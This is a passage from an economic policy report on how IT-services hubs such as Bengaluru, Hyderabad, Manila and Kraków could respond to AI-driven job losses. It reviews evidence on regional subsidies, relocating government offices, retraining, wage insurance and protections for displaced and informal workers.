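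All of that net benefit came from the infrastructure making workers more productive. Factories also gained from being near other factories, but the rest of the country lost as much from having fewer of them. A state government might not mind losses in other states, but India's national government should if Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh are bidding for the same offices.

European Union funds have a more mixed record. For years the EU gave its largest regional grants to regions where output per head was below 75 percent of the EU average. Regions just above and just below that line are much alike, but normally only those below it qualified, so comparing them gives a fair test of the grants. *Going NUTS* (Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, 2009) found that output per head grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster in regions that got the money, but employment grew no faster. Each euro of grants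 returned about €1.20 of output.

The same economists later added newer data. *Effects of EU Regional Policy* (2016) reports some employment gains after 2000 and cites their earlier finding that the money did less in regions with few educated workers or poor local government. Most regions also did better when they spread the money over several kinds of project. The 2018 version, however, reports that growth slowed when a region lost its status, and the earlier gains more or less vanished.

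Two differences help explain why the Tennessee Valley kept its factories when the European gains faded. The American subsidy was far larger relative to local incomes than the EU grants, which averaged between 1 and 2 percent of a region's output. It also brought cheap electricity to places that had little, which probably changes a region more than adding another road where there are already roads.

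Bengaluru has obvious gaps of its own. Gupta and Sachdeva (2025), in *Bengaluru Faces Urban Breakdown*, report that commuters travelling 10 kilometres at peak hours spent 117 hours a year on the trip in 2024, compared with 85 in Hyderabad. The city's groundwater is over-exploited, and its growth slowed from 10 percent a year before 2018 to 6.6 percent over the next five years. Gupta and Sachdeva blame infrastructure for much of the slowdown. It is hard to tell how much infrastructure contributed, because the pandemic fell in the same period and a city that has become much larger rarely keeps growing at 10 percent.

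Better water and transport would still be a sound investment, because hospitals, factories and software companies all need them. Investing in infrastructure therefore depends less on the success of one industry than a subsidy does, unless the project mainly serves one industry, as a railway line built to carry programmers to business parks would.

### Universities and research

Factory cities near old universities recovered better, and counties with teachers' colleges lost fewer jobs than counties with asylums. Neither finding shows how much a new university would help. *The Economic Impact of Universities* (Valero and Van Reenen, 2019) uses records of nearly 15,000 universities in 78 countries. Where the number of universities per resident rose by 10 percent, later output per head was about 0.4 percent higher. The effect is small, and some of it may arise because governments open universities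 where they expect growth.

Adding university places in engineering would suit Bengaluru poorly, because companies there are hiring fewer engineering graduates. Research funding fits better, since it pays salaries with money from outside the city, as federal grants did in Pittsburgh. India spends well under 1 percent of its output on research, compared with more than 3 percent in the United States. In November 2025 the national government launched a fund of one trillion rupees, about $11 billion, to finance private research. Bengaluru could win a good share of it because it already has the Indian Institute of Science and the headquarters of the space agency.

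But research employs few people per dollar spent, and AI can increasingly do parts of it. Work that needs a laboratory, such as testing drugs or materials, is probably safer than research on software.

### Moving government offices

A government can bring jobs to a city directly by moving some of its own there. After a review in 2004, Britain moved about 25,000 civil service jobs out of London and the South East. Faggio found in *Relocation of Public Sector Workers* that private employment then rose, mainly in services, in the places that received them.

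The benefits of relocating public sector jobs tend to stay close to the new offices. One study in What Works Growth's *Public sector relocation* (2023) finds the clearest gains within a kilometre, in businesses such as catering, consultancy and legal work, and no effect on manufacturing. The BBC's move to Salford likewise helped the media district more than the wider city region.

The largest experiment was Bonn, which became the seat of the West German government after the Second World War. *The impact of public employment* (Becker, Heblich and Sturm, 2021) compares it with similar German cities. Each additional public job created just over one private job outside industry but eliminated about 0.2 industrial jobs, probably because the government bid up wages and house prices. That is better than the average of 0.25 private jobs per public job reported by What Works Growth, but Becker, Heblich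 and Sturm consider it modest for a national capital. Bonn probably also got extra money for museums and concert halls. They warn in VoxEU that more ordinary government offices could have even less effect, and doubt that public employment is "a magic bullet to kickstart a local economy".

South Korea has gone further than Britain. It moved more than 150 public bodies out of the Seoul area, most of them to ten purpose-built "innovation cities". Barreto and colleagues say the policy aimed to spread both jobs and technology. The Korea Development Institute, a government research body, found in 2021 that the new cities at first attracted people from greater Seoul but later drew them mostly from nearby towns, much as the Opportunity Zones drew jobs from nearby areas.

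Public offices would suit an IT-services hub better than they suited a steel town, because a laid-off accounts clerk can process pensions. After a wave of redundancies, the government also wouldn't be taking workers whom private firms needed. What Works Growth's *Assessing the local economic impacts of public sector relocation* (2023) advises cities to count the posts that will be new to the area and those the employer will have to fill locally, instead of relying on the announced total.

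Relocation programmes are small compared with the job losses a large city could face. If Bengaluru lost 30 percent of its IT jobs, or 360,000, replacing them would take the equivalent of 14 British relocation programmes. Governments can also use AI to do relocated work such as processing pensions, although they can choose to adopt it slowly.

### Advice and training for local firms

Some governments help small firms with problems they can't easily solve alone, such as finding foreign customers, reorganizing production or training staff for a particular job. American programmes like these mostly serve manufacturers. Bartik argued in a 2020 review that they create jobs at a third or less of the cost of tax incentives. He reasoned that a large company can buy good advice itself, but a small one often doesn't know what advice it needs, so the help is worth more to the firm than it costs the government.

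In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to a random selection of textile plants near Mumbai, India. The plants began to record defects, track stock and maintain their machines on a schedule. Within a year their productivity was 17 percent higher than that of plants given only a short diagnosis, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than anything available on tax zones, though the experiment covered only 17 firms.

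A similar service could help a small outsourcing company in Kochi or Kraków to stop selling hours and start selling a finished product. It couldn't be large at first, because good consultants are scarce. It might also reduce employment, since the quickest way to raise productivity in such a company is often to use AI for work that juniors used to do. The case for it rests on the firm winning enough new customers to need them again. (Retraining people who have already lost their jobs is a different kind of help.)

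### More industries

A city with many industries loses less when one of them fails. Barreto and colleagues recommend diversification for this reason, and suggest teaching skills that several industries use and attracting foreign investors in new fields. They also cite evidence by Moretti and Yi (2024) that workers adapt better in large, dense labour markets. This partly conflicts with the case for diversification, because specialization can also give workers many employers to choose from. A programmer who loses a job in Bengaluru can try hundreds of other software companies, which helps as long as those companies are still hiring.

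Diversifying a large hub takes a long time. Gupta and Sachdeva estimate that information and communications technology grew from 20 percent of Bengaluru's output in 2000 to 53 percent in 2018. IT provides only about a fifth of the city's jobs, so the average IT job must produce roughly four times as much as the average job outside IT. Replacing the output of 360,000 lost IT jobs would take about 1.5 million jobs outside IT.

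To reduce IT's share of jobs from 21 to 15 percent without losing any IT jobs, the city's other industries would have to grow from 4.4 million jobs to 6.8 million. At 2 percent a year, that would take 22 years.

It also matters which industries the city adds. Banking, law, advertising and design would make Bengaluru look more diverse on the Krugman index, but AI can do much of that work too. Medicine, tourism, construction and manufacturing would offer better protection. Adding a different kind of customer would also help. An Indian software firm that serves Indian hospitals doesn't lose its contracts when an American bank buys an AI system, though the hospitals may eventually buy one too.

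### Should India turn to factories?

In *Factories to the fore* (March 2026), Ashish Dhawan and Piyush Doshi, who run an Indian foundation, propose that India as a whole turn to manufacturing. They point out that IT services earn over $254 billion a year abroad and help pay for a goods trade deficit of more than $300 billion. If those earnings fell sharply, the rupee would fall sharply too, and the government might have to raise interest rates and cut spending. A cheaper rupee would also make Indian goods easier to sell abroad.

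They note that manufacturing produces 13 percent of India's output, compared with 25 to 32 percent in the East Asian countries that grew fastest. Their plan has five parts:

- a task force to court 20 large foreign manufacturers
- lower tariffs on materials and components
- ready-made industrial sites with light regulation
- a simpler second round of production subsidies
- faster deregulation

The first round of subsidies paid companies for additional sales of goods made in India. Since the 2020–21 financial year, electronics production has risen by 146 percent, and phone exports have grown eightfold.

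Their warning reflects only one side of the forecast by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute. NITI Aayog warned that employment in the technology sector could fall from 7.5 million to 6 million by 2031, but it also described a scenario in which AI creates up to four million jobs if India prepares well.

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, has questioned India's success in electronics. If a factory assembles a $500 phone from $400 of imported parts, exports rise by $500 but India earns only $100. He and the economist Rohit Lamba argue that India has a better chance in services and design than in copying China's factories. Their case looked stronger before AI could write most software. In an earlier push, the government set out in 2014 to raise manufacturing to 25 percent of output, but the share has barely moved since. Dhawan and Doshi answer that bad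 policy caused the failure and better policy can correct it. This is plausible, but earlier reformers believed it too.

New factories may do less for an IT hub, because they may not employ the people who lose IT jobs or even be in the same city. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, hired nearly 30,000 people at a new plant near Bengaluru's airport in 2025. Most were young women in their first factory job. The workers' wages add substantially to the local economy and support the same kinds of shop as a programmer's. But few laid-off programmers would take these jobs, which pay much less than their old ones.

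More factories are sensible insurance for India against a fall in IT exports, since AI can't yet do most physical work. But they are at best a partial replacement for IT in Bengaluru, because most manufacturers want cheap land, which the city doesn't have.

### What the hubs are offering

Karnataka is trying to spread technology work beyond Bengaluru. A policy from late 2024 aims for 500 new global capability centres and 350,000 jobs by 2029. An IT policy approved in November 2025 will spend about 4.5 billion rupees, or $50 million, over five years. It reserves many of its benefits, including help with rent, for companies that set up in smaller cities such as Mysuru and Mangaluru.

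The state has also promised 10 billion rupees for a programme meant to create 500,000 jobs outside the capital. That is 20,000 rupees, or about $225, per job. Even the British grants cost $6,300 per job, so the target isn't credible unless private investors supply nearly all the money.

Moving software work to Mysuru would relieve Bengaluru's roads and give smaller cities a share of the income. It wouldn't reduce the state's exposure to AI, because the work is the same. Some software work is spreading anyway. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India's Tech Geography in Transition* describes employers moving into cities such as Kochi and Ahmedabad because costs have risen in the older hubs.

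Politicians in Karnataka are also under pressure over who gets the jobs. In 2024, after the industry protested, the state government shelved a bill that would have reserved at least half of management posts and 70 percent of other posts in private companies for local people. Attar, Chandrashekar and Raju report in The News Minute that a group campaigning for speakers of Kannada, the state's main language, visited hundreds of technology companies in November 2026 to ask how many Kannada speakers they employ. The Empowerment Zones also favoured local residents, with some success, but did so by paying employers to hire them. A quota without a payment would give companies another reason to choose Hyderabad.

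Telangana has more to fall back on than Karnataka in one respect, because Hyderabad makes a large share of India's medicines and vaccines. The state is trying to attract more drug companies and plans a new city on about 30,000 acres south of Hyderabad for technology, health care and manufacturing. New cities usually take decades to fill, so this one may do little for people who lose jobs in the next few years.

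Andhra Pradesh, which lost Hyderabad when Telangana became a separate state in 2014, has made the most aggressive offers. In 2025 it gave TCS 21 acres in the port city of Visakhapatnam for 99 paise, about one American cent, in return for a promise of 12,000 jobs. Some of those jobs may move from Hyderabad or Bengaluru.

That October, Google announced that it would spend $15 billion over five years on data centres in Visakhapatnam. Building them will employ thousands of people, but a large data centre typically needs only a few hundred permanent staff. The IT minister of Karnataka, which competes with Andhra Pradesh for investment, put Andhra Pradesh's incentives at 220 billion rupees, or roughly $2.5 billion. That would be $2.5 million per job if the site ended up with 1,000 permanent jobs, and still $500,000 per job if it ended up with 5,000.

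The data centres make little sense as a replacement for call centres and software offices, though supporters expect them to attract other companies and to justify new power lines and undersea cables. Data centres can also bring in substantial tax revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more of them than almost anywhere else, taxes on them fund a large part of the county's budget. But a state that waives taxes to attract a data centre gives up much of that benefit.

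The Philippines has relied on tax law. Under an act of November 2024, qualifying companies can pay 20 percent tax on their profits and deduct an extra half of their direct labour costs. A profitable call centre therefore saves an extra 10 pesos in tax for every 100 it pays its staff. It can also deduct the full cost of some training twice, which saves an extra 20 pesos for every 100 it spends. The company keeps its tax benefits if up to half of its staff work from home, so some jobs can move from Manila to smaller towns.

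These terms help the Philippines compete with India, and the training support is well targeted. A 10 percent discount on wages won't keep many jobs that AI can do for much less. It also does nothing for a company when it is making no profit, which is when redundancies are most likely.

Kraków has had less to offer, partly because the national government sets most taxes. Its technology park can approve income tax relief for new investment, including in some business services, and it supports start-ups. An established office that is shrinking gets little from either. If it automates, it might even qualify for relief on the new equipment. Kraków's best protection may be that it also has one of Poland's leading universities, large hospitals and millions of tourists a year.

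### What Bengaluru's government could afford

State-appointed officials have run Bengaluru for years. Gupta and Sachdeva wrote in October 2025 that the city had held no council election since the last council's term ended in 2020. State agencies control its water, buses and much of its planning. In September 2025 Karnataka replaced the single municipal corporation with five, under an authority that the state's chief minister leads.

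Splitting Bengaluru into separate corporations could make a shock harder to absorb. The eastern corporation contains many of the largest business parks and collects a great deal of property tax, which the poorer districts no longer share automatically. It would lose the most if the offices emptied. Detroit's suburbs show the risk that can arise when richer and poorer parts of one labour market have separate budgets, though the state could move money between Bengaluru's corporations.

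Gupta and Sachdeva also report that Bengaluru's corporation spent only a quarter as much as Hyderabad's on running costs in the year to March 2024, though it served 25 percent more people. That would be a fifth as much per resident, a gap that looks too large. Bengaluru's total budget for 2025–26, including construction and state grants, was about 199 billion rupees, more than twice Hyderabad's, so the comparison may draw on different kinds of accounts.

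Even the larger figure, about $2.3 billion, is small for the city's size, at roughly $160 per resident. Replacing 360,000 lost IT jobs over ten years at $15,000 each, the lowest figure in the cost table, would take $540 million a year, almost a quarter of the budget. At $88,000 each, replacing them would take the city's entire budget for 14 years.

The city's revenue might hold up better than Detroit's did, at least at first, because the city depends heavily on property tax and state grants and gets no direct share of its residents' income tax. Kraków is more exposed because Polish cities receive a fixed percentage of their residents' taxable income. If well-paid staff lose their jobs or leave, Kraków's budget soon shrinks, but it still has to run the same trams.

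More money and an elected council would help Bengaluru fix its roads and drains, but the contrast between Greater Manchester and the West Midlands suggests that formal powers alone don't bring employers. Bengaluru would also find it difficult to keep to a long-term plan like Manchester's when the state can postpone elections and redraw the city's boundaries.

For the next few years, only the state or national government could pay for a serious response. Karnataka's budget for 2025–26 was about 4.1 trillion rupees, or $47 billion, so $540 million a year would be a little over 1 percent of it. The state would have to raise that money while its revenue from fuel, cars and property sales in Bengaluru was falling.

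## What happened to displaced workers, and what helped them

A subsidy that brings new employers to a city may do little for the people who lost their jobs there. Autor and colleagues show why by splitting the change in an area's factory jobs into four flows of people:

change in factory jobs = net moves from other local industries + net moves from other areas + net entry from outside work + (young people starting − older workers reaching 65)

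Factory employment falls by 100 whether a mill dismisses 100 people who then stay out of work or hires nobody to replace 100 people who retire.

### A new generation took the new jobs

Much of the American decline in factory jobs came from employers not replacing workers who retired. An area that had 100,000 working-age adults in 2000, and whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average, had about 1,380 fewer factory jobs by 2019 than it would have had with average exposure. Factory workers moving into other local industries account for only about 200 of these jobs. About 750 were jobs that young people would otherwise have taken.

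The same area gained about 3,490 jobs outside manufacturing. Young entrants, defined as people who were under 18 in 2000, account for about 2,430 of them, though some were 36 by the end of the period. Many of the other new workers were immigrants in their first recorded American job.

The area gained a net 2,110 jobs, 62 percent of them in the bottom third of the national earnings range and only 6 percent in the top third. Health care and education provided more than half of the growth outside manufacturing. Autor and colleagues suggest that retired factory workers helped pay for this growth, because their pensions and Medicare brought federal money into the area.

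Barreto and colleagues applied the same method to Canada and nine western European countries, including Germany, and counted imports from eastern Europe as well as from China. The table gives the effect by 2018 of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to these imports, per 1,000 working-age adults at the start of the period.

| | Factory jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | −5 | +7 | +2 |
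| Germany | −10 | +21 | +11 |
| United States | −13 | +27 | +14 |
| Canada | −4 | Slight fall | Fall |

In the United States and western Europe, new jobs took more than a decade to outnumber the lost ones. Net moves into other industries accounted for 14 percent of the decline in factory employment in the United States and 12 percent in western Europe. Net moves between regions accounted for another 15 and 13 percent, respectively. The rest came from people starting or leaving work.

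The jobs that replaced factory work in western Europe were better than those in America, with about as many in high-wage industries as in low-wage ones. But migrants from eastern Europe filled many of them after the western countries lifted their restrictions, so these gains also went largely to people who had not lost factory jobs.

The original American factory workers suffered more in pay than in employment. In 2010 their employment rate was about one percentage point lower in the more exposed areas, and by 2019 the gap was about a third of a point. But many had moved into lower-paying industries. Middle earners became less likely to reach the top third of earnings, even if they stayed in manufacturing. These averages include the many workers who never lost their jobs, so they understate the harm to those who did.

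### What a lost job costs

The classic estimate of that harm comes from *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which studied Pennsylvania workers who left shrinking firms between 1980 and 1986. All had worked for the same employer for at least six years, and that employer had cut its workforce by at least 30 percent from its late-1970s peak.

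They compared these workers with others who kept their jobs throughout. The figures below are for people who lost their jobs in the last three months of 1981.

| Average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their jobs | $21,868 | $19,759 | −$2,109 |
| Kept their jobs | $24,672 | $27,767 | +$3,095 |

The displaced workers' pay fell by about $2,100 a year, and they also missed a $3,100 raise they would probably have received. Their total loss was about $5,200 a year, or 24 percent of their earlier pay. Across all the workers in the study, the average loss five years after leaving their jobs was about 25 percent.

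The true loss may be higher. A quarter of the long-serving workers who left their jobs never appeared in the state's payroll records again, and the estimate excludes them because some had moved away or become self-employed. Counting them all as earning nothing would add about 15 percentage points to the loss.

The same economists' *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) reports that the losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with the local labour market and the worker's old industry. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek 2010) reports smaller losses in Connecticut, of up to 15 percent after six years. One reason is that more of the displaced workers in Pennsylvania had claimed unemployment benefits, and claimants suffered most of the losses in both states.

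Long-serving steelworkers had a lot to lose because their skills suited one employer, their union had negotiated their pay, and their raises came with seniority. Programmers' skills are more general, so a programmer in Bengaluru who lost a job would normally lose less income. But if AI lowers the value of those skills everywhere, programmers who find new jobs will also earn less, and many who keep their jobs may too.

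### Retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the main American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. It stopped accepting new groups of workers when its legal authority expired in July 2022.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said that the government's promise to retrain factory workers after the 1994 North American trade agreement "didn't work", Angelo reports. A large official evaluation in 2012 supports his claim. Four years after losing their jobs, workers in the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program still earned less than similar laid-off workers outside it, partly because they had spent so long in training.

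Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is more favourable about retraining. Some of the officials who decided which layoffs qualified for help were stricter than others, so whether similar workers got it depended partly on luck. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end, so retraining seems to have helped only for a while.

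Training has worked better when employers helped design it. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomized trials of American programmes that trained people for growing industries such as health care and IT. In the most successful programmes, participants' earnings rose by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. The programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, and most participants had been in low-paid work, so a former senior engineer might gain much less.

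Involving employers also shows whether the jobs exist. A government that pays for a course in software testing is guessing that companies will still need testers when the course ends, while a hospital that agrees to interview everyone who passes a course has at least identified some vacancies. But the hospital might have trained and hired the same people at its own expense without public money.

### Wage insurance

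Wage insurance pays people who take a new job for less than they used to earn. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 or over as an alternative to training:

yearly payment = ½ × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay)

Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 a year received $5,000 a year for up to two years. Total payments could not exceed $10,000, and people whose new jobs paid more than $50,000 a year did not qualify.

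Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Other benefits, especially disability insurance, also become easier to get at 50, so the economists subtracted the difference they found at the same age among people whose TAA applications had failed. Their data covers 76,500 workers.

People eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working during the first two years than people just too young to qualify. Not counting the insurance payments, they earned about $18,000 more over four years than the younger group, who earned about $69,000. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner, and the economists found no evidence that people settled for worse jobs. The programme paid for itself by increasing tax revenue and reducing spending on unemployment benefits.

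The younger workers had to train to get their extended benefits, which may have delayed their return to work. If so, some of the gain from wage insurance came from avoiding that delay, although Hyman and his co-authors' model of job search suggests that the result does not depend on this. An earlier study, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), used data from Virginia and found that wage insurance and training may have had similar effects in the long run. Even so, getting people back to work sooner is an advantage.

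Eligibility rules also affect how many workers wage insurance helps. Canada tested a more generous version that covered 75 percent of the drop in pay, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. A German scheme required workers to apply before starting the new job, and few used it.

Wage insurance would suit a payroll clerk in Kraków who could quickly find other office work at lower pay. A minimum age of 50 would exclude most people in the hubs, so a government would have to lower it. The policy would also be less likely to pay for itself in India or the Philippines, where the government saves little on unemployment benefits when someone returns to work. Wage insurance also works only if there are jobs to take. If thousands of former programmers applied for the same few vacancies, a subsidy might mostly change who got them.

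### Notice and transfer companies

Searching for a job is easier for people who still have one. In Sweden, many workers have a right to longer notice before a layoff once they reach 55. *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff*, by Cederlöf and colleagues, uses such rules to test the effect of extra notice. Workers with longer notice spent less time out of work and earned more in their next job. But people who know they are leaving may work less hard for their employer.

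German employers often extend this period with a transfer company, a temporary employer that takes on redundant staff for up to a year and helps them train and look for work. The national employment agency pays these workers 60 percent of their lost take-home pay, or 67 percent if they have children, and the old employer usually adds to it. There is little rigorous evidence on these companies.

The evidence for an older Austrian scheme is stronger. When the state steel company began cutting thousands of jobs in the late 1980s, it set up a foundation where former employees could train for up to four years. The company, the unemployment fund and the remaining steelworkers shared the cost. The economist Rudolf Winter-Ebmer found that in the five years after leaving the foundation, participants worked and earned more than steelworkers who had not joined. Joining was voluntary, so participants'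 motivation may explain some of the difference.

Kraków could afford something similar. Employers there planned to dismiss 4,443 people in 2025. Paying each of them 60 percent of the city's median wage for six months would cost about 147 million zlotys, or €35 million, not including any training. The multinational companies that own the offices could reasonably pay part of it.

### Moving away or retiring early

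Several countries help unemployed people take jobs in other regions. Barreto and colleagues report that Austria pays up to €260 a month towards travel and €400 a month towards a second home. *The return to labor market mobility* (Caliendo and colleagues, 2017) found that unemployed Germans who moved with a relocation grant got better-paid and more stable jobs than those who did not receive one, mainly because they had searched more widely.

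Relocation grants probably won't persuade many people to leave. Notowidigdo found that moving costs were modest in the United States, so paying them solves only a small part of the problem. Family ties, childcare and housing prices in successful cities are harder to change. A grant might help a data-entry clerk leave Kraków for a hospital job in another town, but it would do much less for a programmer whose skills are losing value in every city.

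Early retirement gives older workers a secure income and spares them a job search that may fail. During its steel crisis, Austria extended unemployment benefits in some districts to about four years for people over 50, and many of them never returned to work. In *Fatal Attraction?* (2010), Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller found that each extra year of early retirement raised men's risk of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points, with no such effect for women. Early retirement would also help little in Bengaluru or Manila, where most workers are decades from a pension.

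### People who never get the first job

All these measures help people who have already held a job. In the hubs, much of the early harm may fall on people who haven't, because companies seem to be cutting junior hiring before cutting existing staff. A graduate who was never hired by an IT company gets no notice or severance, and has no previous salary on which to base wage insurance.

Young people stopped entering American factories too, but hospitals, schools and shops were hiring. The hubs would face a harder problem if AI eliminates the entry-level office jobs that young people took after manufacturing declined.

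Starting work in a recession can lower earnings, though it is usually less damaging than losing a long-held job. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9 percent less than those who graduated in better times. The gap closed within about ten years, partly because the recession graduates moved to better employers. If AI permanently removes junior jobs, later graduates may not have better employers to move to.

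Help for beginners would therefore have to start before they are on a payroll, through paid apprenticeships or courses that lead to jobs outside IT. Under a scheme that runs until July 2027, India already pays employers up to 3,000 rupees a month for two years for each additional employee. That is about 8 percent of a starting programmer's salary, probably enough to sway only a company undecided about hiring a junior.

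### Legal protection in the hubs

The law protects IT workers very differently in the three countries. The table shows the minimum protection for an employee with five years' service whose employer no longer needs the job.

| | Notice | Severance | Unemployment benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 month | About 2.5 months' pay | None for most IT staff |
| Philippines | 1 month | 5 months' pay, or 2.5 if the employer is cutting jobs to avoid losses | Half of insured pay for up to 2 months |
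| Poland | 3 months | 2 months' pay | About 1,800 zlotys a month for 3 months, then 1,400, usually for 3 more |

India's figures come from the Industrial Relations Code, which took effect in November 2025. The code requires large factories, but not IT offices, to get government permission before dismissing staff. It excludes managers, as well as supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month. Lawyers disagree about which software engineers it covers. Unions accuse IT companies of pressing employees to resign, and those who resign can lose their severance. India's unemployment allowance covers only members of a state insurance scheme, which most IT staff earn too much to join. Many would have to live on their savings if they lost their jobs, including their compulsory retirement fund.

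The Philippines has the most generous severance for long-serving staff, at a month's pay for each year of service. Its labour code covers jobs lost to "labor-saving devices", which should include AI software. But call-centre agents change employers often, and someone with two years' service would get only two months' pay. The unemployment benefit also has a low ceiling.

Poland gives workers more time, with three months' notice after three years' service. An employer planning to dismiss at least 50 people within three months has to agree with the labour office on how to help them. Only employers with at least 20 staff have to pay severance, and many Polish programmers are self-employed contractors with no legal right to it. Unemployment benefit is small, at about a fifth of Kraków's median pay.

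The director of Kraków's labour office told XYZ that experienced specialists should find work fairly quickly, but that people from routine jobs may need retraining. The office meets employers to ask which skills they want. A recruiter quoted in the same article says new vacancies largely offset the disappearing jobs. That may be true of the total number of jobs, but most of the new ones require experience in business services, so they are of little help to recent graduates.

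### Cooks, drivers and guards

The OECD's *Place-based policies for displaced workers* (2025) examines eight past disruptions and warns that a major employer's decline can cause job losses at its suppliers too. TAA covered some suppliers' workers as well as those at the factory that lost business to imports. In the hubs, the equivalent workers are the guards, cleaners and canteen staff in business parks, who usually work for contractors, so a support programme that covers only the software company's own employees would miss them.

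Drivers, cooks and domestic workers are even harder to reach, because many have no written contract. Karnataka passed a law in 2025 charging ride-hailing and delivery platforms a fee to fund their workers' welfare. The money may help after an accident or illness, but it won't replace the fares drivers lose when fewer engineers commute. India guarantees paid work to rural households, so a cook who loses a job in Bengaluru would have to return to a village to claim it. The Philippines offers displaced informal workers short periods of community work at the minimum wage.

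Direct payments would be affordable. If Bengaluru lost 30 percent of its IT jobs, the lower local multiplier implies that about 180,000 other people would lose their jobs too. Giving each of them 10,000 rupees a month for six months would cost 10.8 billion rupees (about $120 million), or roughly 0.3 percent of Karnataka's annual budget.

The difficulty is finding the right people. A software company can give the government a list of the staff it dismissed, but nobody has a list of the cooks those staff stopped employing. The government could instead pay every poor household in the affected districts, which would cost more but wouldn't require a cook to prove who used to pay her.
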